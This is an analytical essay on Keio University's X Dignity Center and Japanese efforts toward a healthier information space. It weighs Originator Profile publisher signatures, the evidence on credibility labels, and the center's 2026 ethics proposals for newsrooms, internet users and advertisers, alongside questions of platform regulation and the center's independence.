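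A valid signature does not show that an article is true, since a newspaper can sign a mistaken report. PPC Land's *Yomiuri and Asahi gain cryptographic IDs* (2026), which draws on reporting by Nieman Lab, quotes Makoto Yoshiike of the partnership that runs the scheme: "We aren't trying to dictate whether the information is accurate or not." The scheme does not authenticate individual photographs or videos either. Readers can be sure whose editorial policy they are looking at, but not that the publisher follows it. Toriumi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the scheme would let users "objectively ascertain" a publisher's trustworthiness.

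PPC Land reported that by August 2026 Japan's two largest newspapers, the *Yomiuri Shimbun* and the *Asahi Shimbun*, had built the scheme into their publishing systems. Tottori Prefecture was using it on its websites, and Dentsu was introducing it for buying advertisements. In May, Chen put the partnership's membership at 48 organizations, but only a handful had fully adopted the technology. The partnership wants 50 major organizations to be using it by early 2027. The browser extension available that summer was a developer tool with 67 users in Chrome's store, and a version for the general public was still to come.

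A bigger limitation is that the signature is part of the web page and isn't included when somebody shares a link on social media. Yoshiike has seen fake copies of *Yomiuri* articles on Facebook, which is the kind of fraud the scheme should help people detect. A reader would have to open the fake page and notice that a badge was missing. Members of the partnership hope that browsers will eventually display the badge without an extension, but that depends on companies such as Google and Apple.

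### Who does the labeling?

Any label gives power to whoever awards it. Toriumi and Yamamoto wrote in 2022 that neutral outside organizations should assess the credibility of media and publish the standards they use, and that platforms should not choose which media to favor. Originator Profile avoids part of the problem because it verifies identity and does not rate quality. Yoshiike says the partnership does not want a "whitelist" of good media.

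Still, the scheme could work like one in practice. The certificate can include membership in industry associations, which established newspapers have but a new outlet or freelance reporter may not. If platforms or advertisers came to prefer signed pages, honest publishers that don't sign theirs could lose readers and income. The center is also close to the scheme's backers. Kurosaka, its deputy director, is secretary general of the partnership, and the center's board includes people from the *Yomiuri* group and Dentsu. The center and the partnership held an event together in October 2025, according to the center's *The Japan News featured the joint symposium*. These ties are a good reason for someone else to test the technology's effects, though they do not make it less sound.

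### Do labels change what people read?

The evidence on credibility labels is discouraging. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (Kevin Aslett, Andrew Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of NewsGuard, a browser extension that Toriumi and Yamamoto cite as an example of what they want. It places ratings of news sites next to links in search results and social media feeds. The researchers randomly encouraged some Americans to install it, surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from unreliable sites. The labels also did not reduce belief in popular falsehoods about COVID-19. There was some evidence of improvement among the people who had been reading the most misinformation and so had the most to gain.

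Showing the publisher's name more prominently may not help much either. Nicholas Dias, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (2020) that it had little effect on whether Americans judged headlines to be accurate. One reason is that headlines from distrusted sites often look implausible anyway.

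Labels about origin can also make people distrust honest content. Kevin Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain pictures and videos with details of their origin and editing history. The details often made people doubt deceptive items, as intended. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, people sometimes disbelieved honest items too. Originator Profile could cause the same problem while most publishers do not use it, although this experiment tested images and videos, not publishers' badges.

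None of these experiments took place in Japan or tested labels together with the education that Toriumi and Yamamoto consider essential. A label may do more for people who have learned what it means, but for now that is a hope. As of May 2026, the partnership behind Originator Profile was still planning research on how users respond to it.

Labels could also work without changing readers' behavior. Advertisers' software can check a signature automatically and block payment for space on a fake page. This would make impersonation less profitable, though it would not give anyone a more varied information diet.

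### Where the food analogy fails

The value of an article depends on what the reader already knows and what she needs to decide, whereas an egg has the same measurable amount of protein for everyone who eats it. Toriumi and colleagues accept that no single indicator can describe all content, and they say researchers still have to define the "nutritional elements" of information.

The idea of immunity is more doubtful. Toriumi and Yamamoto assume that people who consume varied information get better at recognizing falsehoods, but their 2024 paper includes no experiment on this. Variety could just as easily expose people to more false stories. Someone who reads one careful newspaper every day may be better informed than someone who samples ten unreliable websites.

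The analogy also understates the harm to others. A poor diet mainly hurts the person who eats it, whereas someone who believes a false rumor after an earthquake may pass it on and send rescuers to the wrong place. This risk strengthens the case for trying to improve people's information diets, but it weakens the claim that those diets are a matter of personal choice.

The comparison still works well for teaching. It explains an abstract problem quickly and suggests tools that inform people without forbidding them anything, but it cannot show that those tools will work.

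### The freedom to eat badly

Toriumi and colleagues take seriously the objection that professors should not tell people what a healthy information diet is. They warn of "information health fascism" and point out that Nazi Germany misused the idea of health. They read Article 13 of the Constitution as protecting people's right to choose information selectively. In their view, the state may therefore help those who want a better diet but may not impose one. Check-ups and digital diets would be voluntary, and the government could not run them.

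But they make large exceptions. They say that platforms have an obligation to switch to different algorithms during elections, disasters, pandemics and armed conflicts, and for minors. In "elections mode", a platform would present parties and candidates fairly, slow the spread of misinformation and give priority to "highly reliable media outlets", all without the user having to ask.

Disaster mode is reasonable, since people need to find evacuation orders quickly and there is usually an official source for them. Elections are a much harder case. Japan already regulates campaigning closely and requires some broadcasters to carry the parties' messages, so the proposal has precedents. But a campaign is also the worst time for a platform to decide which media are reliable. Supporters of old and new parties got their news very differently in the 2025 upper house election, so giving priority to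 established media could help some parties more than others, even if every article was accurate.

### Do people want it, and would they pay?

A survey by the idea's proponents suggests that people like it. In November 2022, 63% of 2,197 respondents in Japan agreed at least somewhat with "healthy information consumption", and 68% called it important. But the survey defined this as satisfying one's interests while being aware of fake news, filter bubbles and echo chambers, which does not require reading anything one would rather avoid. The sample came from a crowdsourcing service and only 4% were 60 or older, so the results are weak evidence of what older people think.

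Teppei Koguchi, an economist on the center's project, has studied demand more closely with Toshiya Jitsuzumi. In *Analysis of the acceptability of the "information health" concept* (2023), they considered whether the people who benefit from information health could pay for it. In results published with the 2024 proposal, Koguchi reports that people would pay about 100 to 200 yen a month, or roughly one US dollar, for apps that could eliminate filter bubbles and fake news. No such app exists, and people would presumably pay less for one that only reduced these problems.

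Many people also don't think they have a problem. In March 2024, Koguchi asked 757 people in Japan to rate the health of their information consumption from 0 to 100, with 50 as the average for those around them. Their mean answer was 56.4, and the means in the United States, Britain, France and Germany ranged from 60.9 to 65.5. Only 12.7% of the Japanese respondents understood what an echo chamber was, and 11.6% understood filter bubbles. The people who most need a check-up may be the least likely to sign up. Toriumi and colleagues recognize this and suggest incentives for taking part.

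Informational health may be valuable even if its price is low. If one person stops spreading false rumors, most of the benefit goes to other people, and she has no reason to pay for their share. Koguchi therefore mentions public policy as another way to spread the cost. That could be compatible with the ban on government-run check-ups if independent organizations provided the service. The national government already helps fund the partnership behind Originator Profile.

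## What does the center propose, and how does it bear on regulating AI in Japan?

Informational health is mostly about readers. In 2026 the center turned to the organizations that produce, distribute and pay for information. It published a proposal for news organizations in January, a declaration for internet users in March and a draft on advertising in July, all of which rely on voluntary conduct.

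### The proposal to news organizations

Six academics drafted the X Dignity Center's *Proposal on the Role of News Organizations in the AI Era*, dated January 26, 2026. The panel included Yamamoto, Toriumi and Eijiro Mizutani, a media lawyer at Keio who has since explained much of this work to the public. Two law professors from the universities of Tokyo and Kyoto advised the panel, which had no members from news companies.

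The official campaign for a general election began the next day. The center explained in its Japanese press release, Keio University's *慶應義塾大学 X Dignityセンターが「AI時代の報道機関のあり方に関する提言」を公表* (2026), that it chose this moment because the press has an even greater role during elections. The timing was good for publicity, but it left newsrooms only a day before the campaign, which was too short to set up an ethics body.

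The panel begins its seven-part proposal by asking news organizations to reaffirm their public role, and ends by asking them to work with schools and technology companies to teach people how journalism differs from other information. Most of the practical requests come in between. The panel wants news organizations to keep their distance from the attention economy by writing ethical rules for digital publishing and setting up outside bodies to make those rules effective. It also asks them to be more open about how they report and edit, publish a policy on AI, have people check its output and disclose how they use it. The panel accepts that AI can relieve journalists of some routine tasks, but warns that relying on it too much could weaken their skills and blur editorial responsibility.

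During elections and disasters, newsrooms should check and correct influential but doubtful claims. The panel wants election coverage to have "qualitative fairness", which allows editors to treat candidates differently if they can explain why. This is sensible because an editor who must give every candidate equal time cannot spend longer on the one whose claims need checking.

The panel uses two Supreme Court rulings to argue that journalism has a special status. The first, in 1969, concerned a court order for broadcasters to hand over film of clashes at Hakata railway station. The Supreme Court wrote that reporting gives citizens material for judging public affairs and serves their "right to know", and that a freedom accurate reporting requires is "worthy of full respect" in light of Article 21. The second, in 1989, concerned a judge who had stopped a spectator from taking notes in court.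 The Supreme Court said only that the spectator's freedom to take notes was "to be respected". The panel treats this difference in wording as a distinction between news organizations and ordinary citizens.

The distinction exists, but it is narrower than the proposal's English text suggests. In 1969 the court used the phrase "full respect" for newsgathering and put reporting itself directly under Article 21, which protects everyone's expression. It also upheld the order against the broadcasters. The rulings support some extra protection for journalists at work, but they do not give a newspaper article higher constitutional status than a careful blog post. The panel uses them mainly to remind newsrooms of their duties, especially the duty to confirm information with several sources. It argues that this process distinguishes journalism from AI-generated content.

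### Investigating the "new powers"

The panel's most ambitious request is that newsrooms investigate AI itself. It wants them to hire or work with technical experts, analyze the design and behavior of influential AI systems, and report what they find. It also describes certain platforms as "new powers" that may rival the state, and asks journalists to scrutinize them as they scrutinize governments. It argues that a platform can sway public decisions through the design of its AI without any democratic procedure. Yamamoto makes the same point by likening the state to the biblical sea monster Leviathan and platforms to the land monster Behemoth, as Mizutani told the roundtable published by Keio University.

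A newsroom could start with tests that don't require access to a platform's internal systems. For example, it could create accounts that differ only in their stated age or political interests and compare what the platform recommends to each. Volunteers could also share their feeds with reporters through a browser extension similar to the one the American researchers used to rearrange people's X feeds. Such tests can show that a platform favors certain posts, but usually not why.

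Platforms rarely provide the information needed to find out why. Kinugawa, the NHK reporter, told the roundtable that foreign operators sometimes respond to her questions by sending their policies and telling her to read them. Tanihara said that X now limits access to its data and charges for it, and that TikTok gives researchers access only in the United States and Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act entitles approved researchers to request data from the largest platforms, but the panel does not call for a similar right in Japan.

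It also doesn't explain who would pay for the work. Kinugawa feels reporters are "fighting a losing battle", because sending out a false story takes a moment, while checking one takes interviews, editing and time. News companies also have reasons to be both harsh and gentle with platforms, since they compete with them for advertising but depend on them to reach readers. The panel's request that news organizations also monitor one another's use of AI and pursuit of clicks might help with the first problem.

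### The declaration for internet users

The center next produced the "Let's Think About the Future of Digital Ethics!" Declaration for people outside newsrooms. In Keio University's *慶應義塾大学グローバルリサーチインスティテュート X Dignityセンターが「これからのデジタル倫理考えよう！宣言」および新組織の設立を公表* (2026), a press release of March 23, it reasoned that ethical rules for newsrooms are not enough when anyone can publish. It wanted principles that young people would treat as their own concern, without cynicism.

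Under its five guidelines, people should learn how the digital space works, treat one another with respect, create more chances to come across varied information, stop to check the source and evidence before sharing something, and build the future digital space with the next generation. The opening syllables of the guidelines spell *shiritai ne*, roughly "I'd like to know". In the full text, Keio University adds more specific advice, such as remembering that a post can follow someone indefinitely as a "digital tattoo".

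Staff at Dentsu wrote the slogan and designed the artwork. In *What Is "Digital Ethics" for Realizing a Healthy Information Space?* (2026), an interview in Dentsu's own magazine, Dentsu-ho, the art director Tamami Obuchi recalled that the professors' draft read like a stiff legal text. Her team added a cartoon sea bream, whose Japanese name, *tai*, appears in the middle of the slogan. Mizutani liked this because he had feared that professors would sound condescending.

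He also said that the guideline on learning how the digital space works matters most, because a service's design strongly affects what even skilled users see. But understanding a design does not let users change it. Mizutani made a better argument at the roundtable, where he complained that online speech still follows the principle of "buyer beware". Consumer protection moved away from that principle because companies have more power and information than their customers. If the same is true of platforms, advice to users can supplement duties on the companies but not replace them.

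### The draft on advertising

Advertising funds much of what the center objects to. Keio University's *慶應義塾大学グローバルリサーチインスティテュート X Dignity センターが「AI 時代のデジタル広告倫理ヴィジョン」の骨子案を公表* (2026) announces the outline of a "Vision for Digital Advertising Ethics in the AI Era", which the center published on July 16 and presented to advertisers that evening. The center argues that digital advertising supports a system in which "honest people lose out". Careful reporting and safe platform design cost money, and the competition for attention gives companies little reason to pay for them.

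The draft deals in particular with failures of *brand safety* and with *ad fraud*. Software often sells online advertising space automatically, so a company may not know where its advertisements appear. If one runs on a disinformation site, it can damage the company's image, which is a failure of brand safety. Ad fraud is the use of bots or other automated programs to inflate an advertisement's apparent views or clicks. If a company pays 50 yen per click and bots make 2,000 of its 10,000 clicks, it loses 100,000 yen, and the inflated count makes the fraudulent site look like a good place to advertise.

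The six guidelines spell *tsukuritai ne*, or "I'd like to make it". The center asks advertisers to

- act with conviction to create a healthy information space;
- not judge creative work by numbers alone;
- learn about the system and team up with trustworthy businesses;
- put someone in charge and treat the matter as a management issue;
- know where their advertisements go;
- build the future digital space with the next generation.

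It expects the problems to get worse as chatbots begin to carry advertisements and companies use AI to make them. The wording may still change.

This draft is more likely to change behavior than the other two documents, because companies that check where their advertisements go protect their own money and reputation. But their interests only partly match the public's. A cautious advertiser may avoid reports on war and crime as well as fake news, and may be content to appear beside harmless gossip. Mizutani also has doubts about advertisers. He pointed out to the roundtable that Japanese companies had withdrawn advertisements from Fuji TV, and asked how many had reacted when Meta relaxed its hate speech rules in January 2025.

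The guideline about numbers may be the hardest to follow. Taro Magome of Dentsu Digital told the roundtable that clients would like to stop fixating on page views, but that the business largely depends on such figures and nobody has found a way to stop relying on them. Views can mislead. Megu Tosaka, a singer who took part in the Dentsu-ho interview, made a comic series about everyday anger that drew more than 600 million views but got hardly anyone new interested in her music. Her later videos had fewer views but brought more people to her concerts.

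Yahoo! News lets readers mark an article as educational, easy to understand or offering a new perspective, and takes these responses into account when it pays publishers. Mizutani likes the idea, but he worries about a platform that publishers depend on setting the criteria alone.

### The planned organization

The center planned to open an organization on November 1, 2026, to put the documents into practice. It would be centered on a university and bring together news organizations, platforms, creators, advertisers, advertising agencies and students. Mizutani told Dentsu-ho that the organization, perhaps a consortium, would improve media literacy, research the digital space and help the market recognize honest businesses.

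It is unclear whether the organization opened on time. By early December 2026 no report of its launch, name or members was readily available, though it may have started quietly. In March the center said many companies and other bodies had agreed to join, but it named none. Academic Jobs' *Keio University X Dignity Center Launches Cross-Industry Group for AI-Era Information Integrity* reports that Yamaguchi, the *Yomiuri* president, promised to take part. This is weak evidence, because the page is a summary on a recruitment site and gives the wrong month for the January proposal.

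Membership could become valuable, since Tosaka expects people to see creators who join as "reputable" and Mizutani wants advertisers to find places where they can spend with confidence. The organization would then need public rules on whom it admits and expels, because otherwise honest outsiders could lose out, as they could with Originator Profile.

### Do the center's scholars want binding rules?

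None of the three documents calls for new legislation. Yamamoto comes closest in his dialogue with Nagai, where he contrasts platforms with broadcasters and their legal duties, but he does not propose extending broadcasting law to platforms. He expects that once people can recognize reliable information, a market will grow in which companies that provide it do better.

In the same dialogue with Nagai, Yamamoto says media companies should be cautious about using viewing data to recommend content but can be more flexible about using it to target advertisements. This is a surprising distinction for a critic of profiling, especially in an article sponsored by an advertising company. He may think that a targeted shoe advertisement does less harm to public debate than a narrow news feed. But targeting also makes people's attention more valuable to advertisers, which gives media companies another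 reason to try to capture it.

Mizutani told Dentsu-ho that "appropriate regulation is necessary" but that Japan should beware of overregulation and abuse of power where free expression is at stake. He prefers a bottom-up approach. At the roundtable he doubted that stricter laws could eliminate online abuse, partly because the law mainly applies after the harm is done. He favors design changes, such as the prompts Yahoo! News shows to commenters. But he thinks legislation will be necessary in competition policy, to make it easier for people to switch services.

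These remarks are about platforms. Neither man proposed a binding rule for AI models themselves in these conversations.

In April 2024, two companies close to the center, NTT and the *Yomiuri Shimbun*'s holding company, went much further in their *Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI*. The proposal warns that unchecked generative AI could, in the worst case, lead to the collapse of democracy and even to war. The companies wanted Japan to introduce *hard law*, or binding legal duties, "without hesitation" for the use of generative AI in elections and security. They also called for enforceable copyright protection. In other areas they preferred to begin with soft law, because legislation takes time and technology changes quickly.

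This proposal appeared before the X Dignity Center existed. The secretariat was another Keio institute, the Cyber Civilization Research Center, but the two people it named were Yamamoto and Kurosaka, who is now the X Dignity Center's deputy director. Their being named does not show that either man shared the companies' position. In 2024 the companies wanted strong legal restrictions for elections, whereas the center, on the eve of an election in 2026, asked newsrooms to check facts.

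The companies did not specify which uses the law should restrict. A fabricated video of a candidate is an obvious case, but a small party might also use generative AI to translate its manifesto or write subtitles. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed a year later, contains no such ban.

### The constitutional objection and another way to regulate

Tanihara thinks rules based on what people say are "very problematic" under the Constitution. A general law against false information would require officials or platforms to decide what is true, often during a political dispute. A government could use such a law against its critics, and a platform that feared a fine might remove lawful posts. The objection does not rule out every restriction. Japan already has laws against defamation and, as Imako of LY Corporation noted at the roundtable, against publishing false information about election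 candidates. Those laws cover a limited class of statements, unlike a law against "disinformation", which could cover almost anything.

Tanihara would instead give people more power to leave. He has studied Article 6(9) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the very large platforms it covers to let users take their data elsewhere (*data portability*). This matters for social media because people value a service more when their friends use it. Somebody who dislikes X may stay because she would have to rebuild her connections on a rival such as Bluesky. Tanihara described a tool in France that makes moving easier. A user downloads the list of her connections from X and uploads it to a web application, which finds those who also have Bluesky accounts and helps her reconnect with them.

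He would eventually like *interoperability* as well, so that people on different services could exchange posts the way users of different e-mail providers exchange messages. He cites Article 7 of the same Act, but that article, as the EU adopted it in 2022, covers messaging services, not social networks, so Japan would have to go beyond the European model to achieve this.

Portability avoids much of the constitutional problem, because the state doesn't have to judge any post. It also suits Yamamoto's defense of self-determination better than a list of ethical guidelines does, since it gives people an alternative to a feed they dislike. But Mizutani raised the serious objection that a central platform can enforce one set of rules, whereas many small services may moderate badly or not at all. Tanihara acknowledged technical difficulties and the question of whether a user may take other people's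 information with her. People also may not move, since Mizutani observed that many Japanese users have opened Bluesky accounts but the people they follow have mostly stayed on X.

Portability might also divide the public further. Bluesky lets users hide political topics, and Tanihara conceded that some would call this a filter bubble. He puts the right to choose one's own information space first, whereas Yamamoto also wants a shared public.

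The center's voluntary approach fits Japan's present policy, since the government relies mostly on guidance for AI and does not regulate recommendation algorithms. Ethical codes are a reasonable response to false or sensational content, where legislation would most endanger free expression. They are a weaker response to secret algorithms and to users who cannot easily leave a platform, because the state could require data access or portability without deciding what anyone may say. The center could call for such laws and still protect free expression.

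### How independent is the center?

In the March release, Keio University contrasts the center with an industry association. It argues that a university values academic fairness and neutrality and favors no particular interest, so it can get companies to cooperate while "a certain tension" remains between them. This is the center's response to the suspicion that it speaks for the companies it works with.

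This argument has some merit. Academics wrote the January proposal, which asks newspapers to accept outside scrutiny and explain themselves, and that is not simply what a newspaper lobby would want. A project to reform advertising also needs people who know how companies buy and sell it.

But the university's claim to be neutral does not make it so. The *Yomiuri* president chairs the advisory board of a center that tells the public why professional news is special. Dentsu also has a seat on the board, helped create the declaration and published interviews about the work. The July guidelines discuss advertisers' responsibilities at length but do not mention how advertising agencies earn their fees. Yamamoto chaired LY Corporation's expert panel on democracy in the digital age, which issued its final report in March 2024, and Mizutani was a guest speaker. LY Corporation now supports the center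 and is also one of the platforms that journalists would have to scrutinize.

None of this shows that a company changed the documents. The center could make its claim to neutrality easier to check by publishing how much each supporter contributes and who may comment on drafts. A more convincing test would be a study that criticized a supporter by name, such as one comparing clickbait headlines in the *Yomiuri* and other newspapers.

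### Has anyone adopted the proposals?

There is little evidence so far that the center's proposals have been adopted. Its press releases don't mention any newsroom that has rewritten its rules, advertiser that has moved its spending or ministry that has taken up a recommendation. Its scholars' ideas could still reach official guidance without being credited to the center, because Mizutani belongs to the communications ministry's working group on digital advertising and Yamamoto also advises the ministry.

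Some newsrooms began doing part of what the center recommends before its January 2026 proposal. In June 2025, according to Nagai, members of Japan's newspaper association announced that they would rethink their election coverage to help voters decide. For the upper house election that July, NHK published the full text of every candidate's first speech, with notes where necessary, and Imako saw many newspapers and television stations checking facts. The proposal may encourage them to continue.
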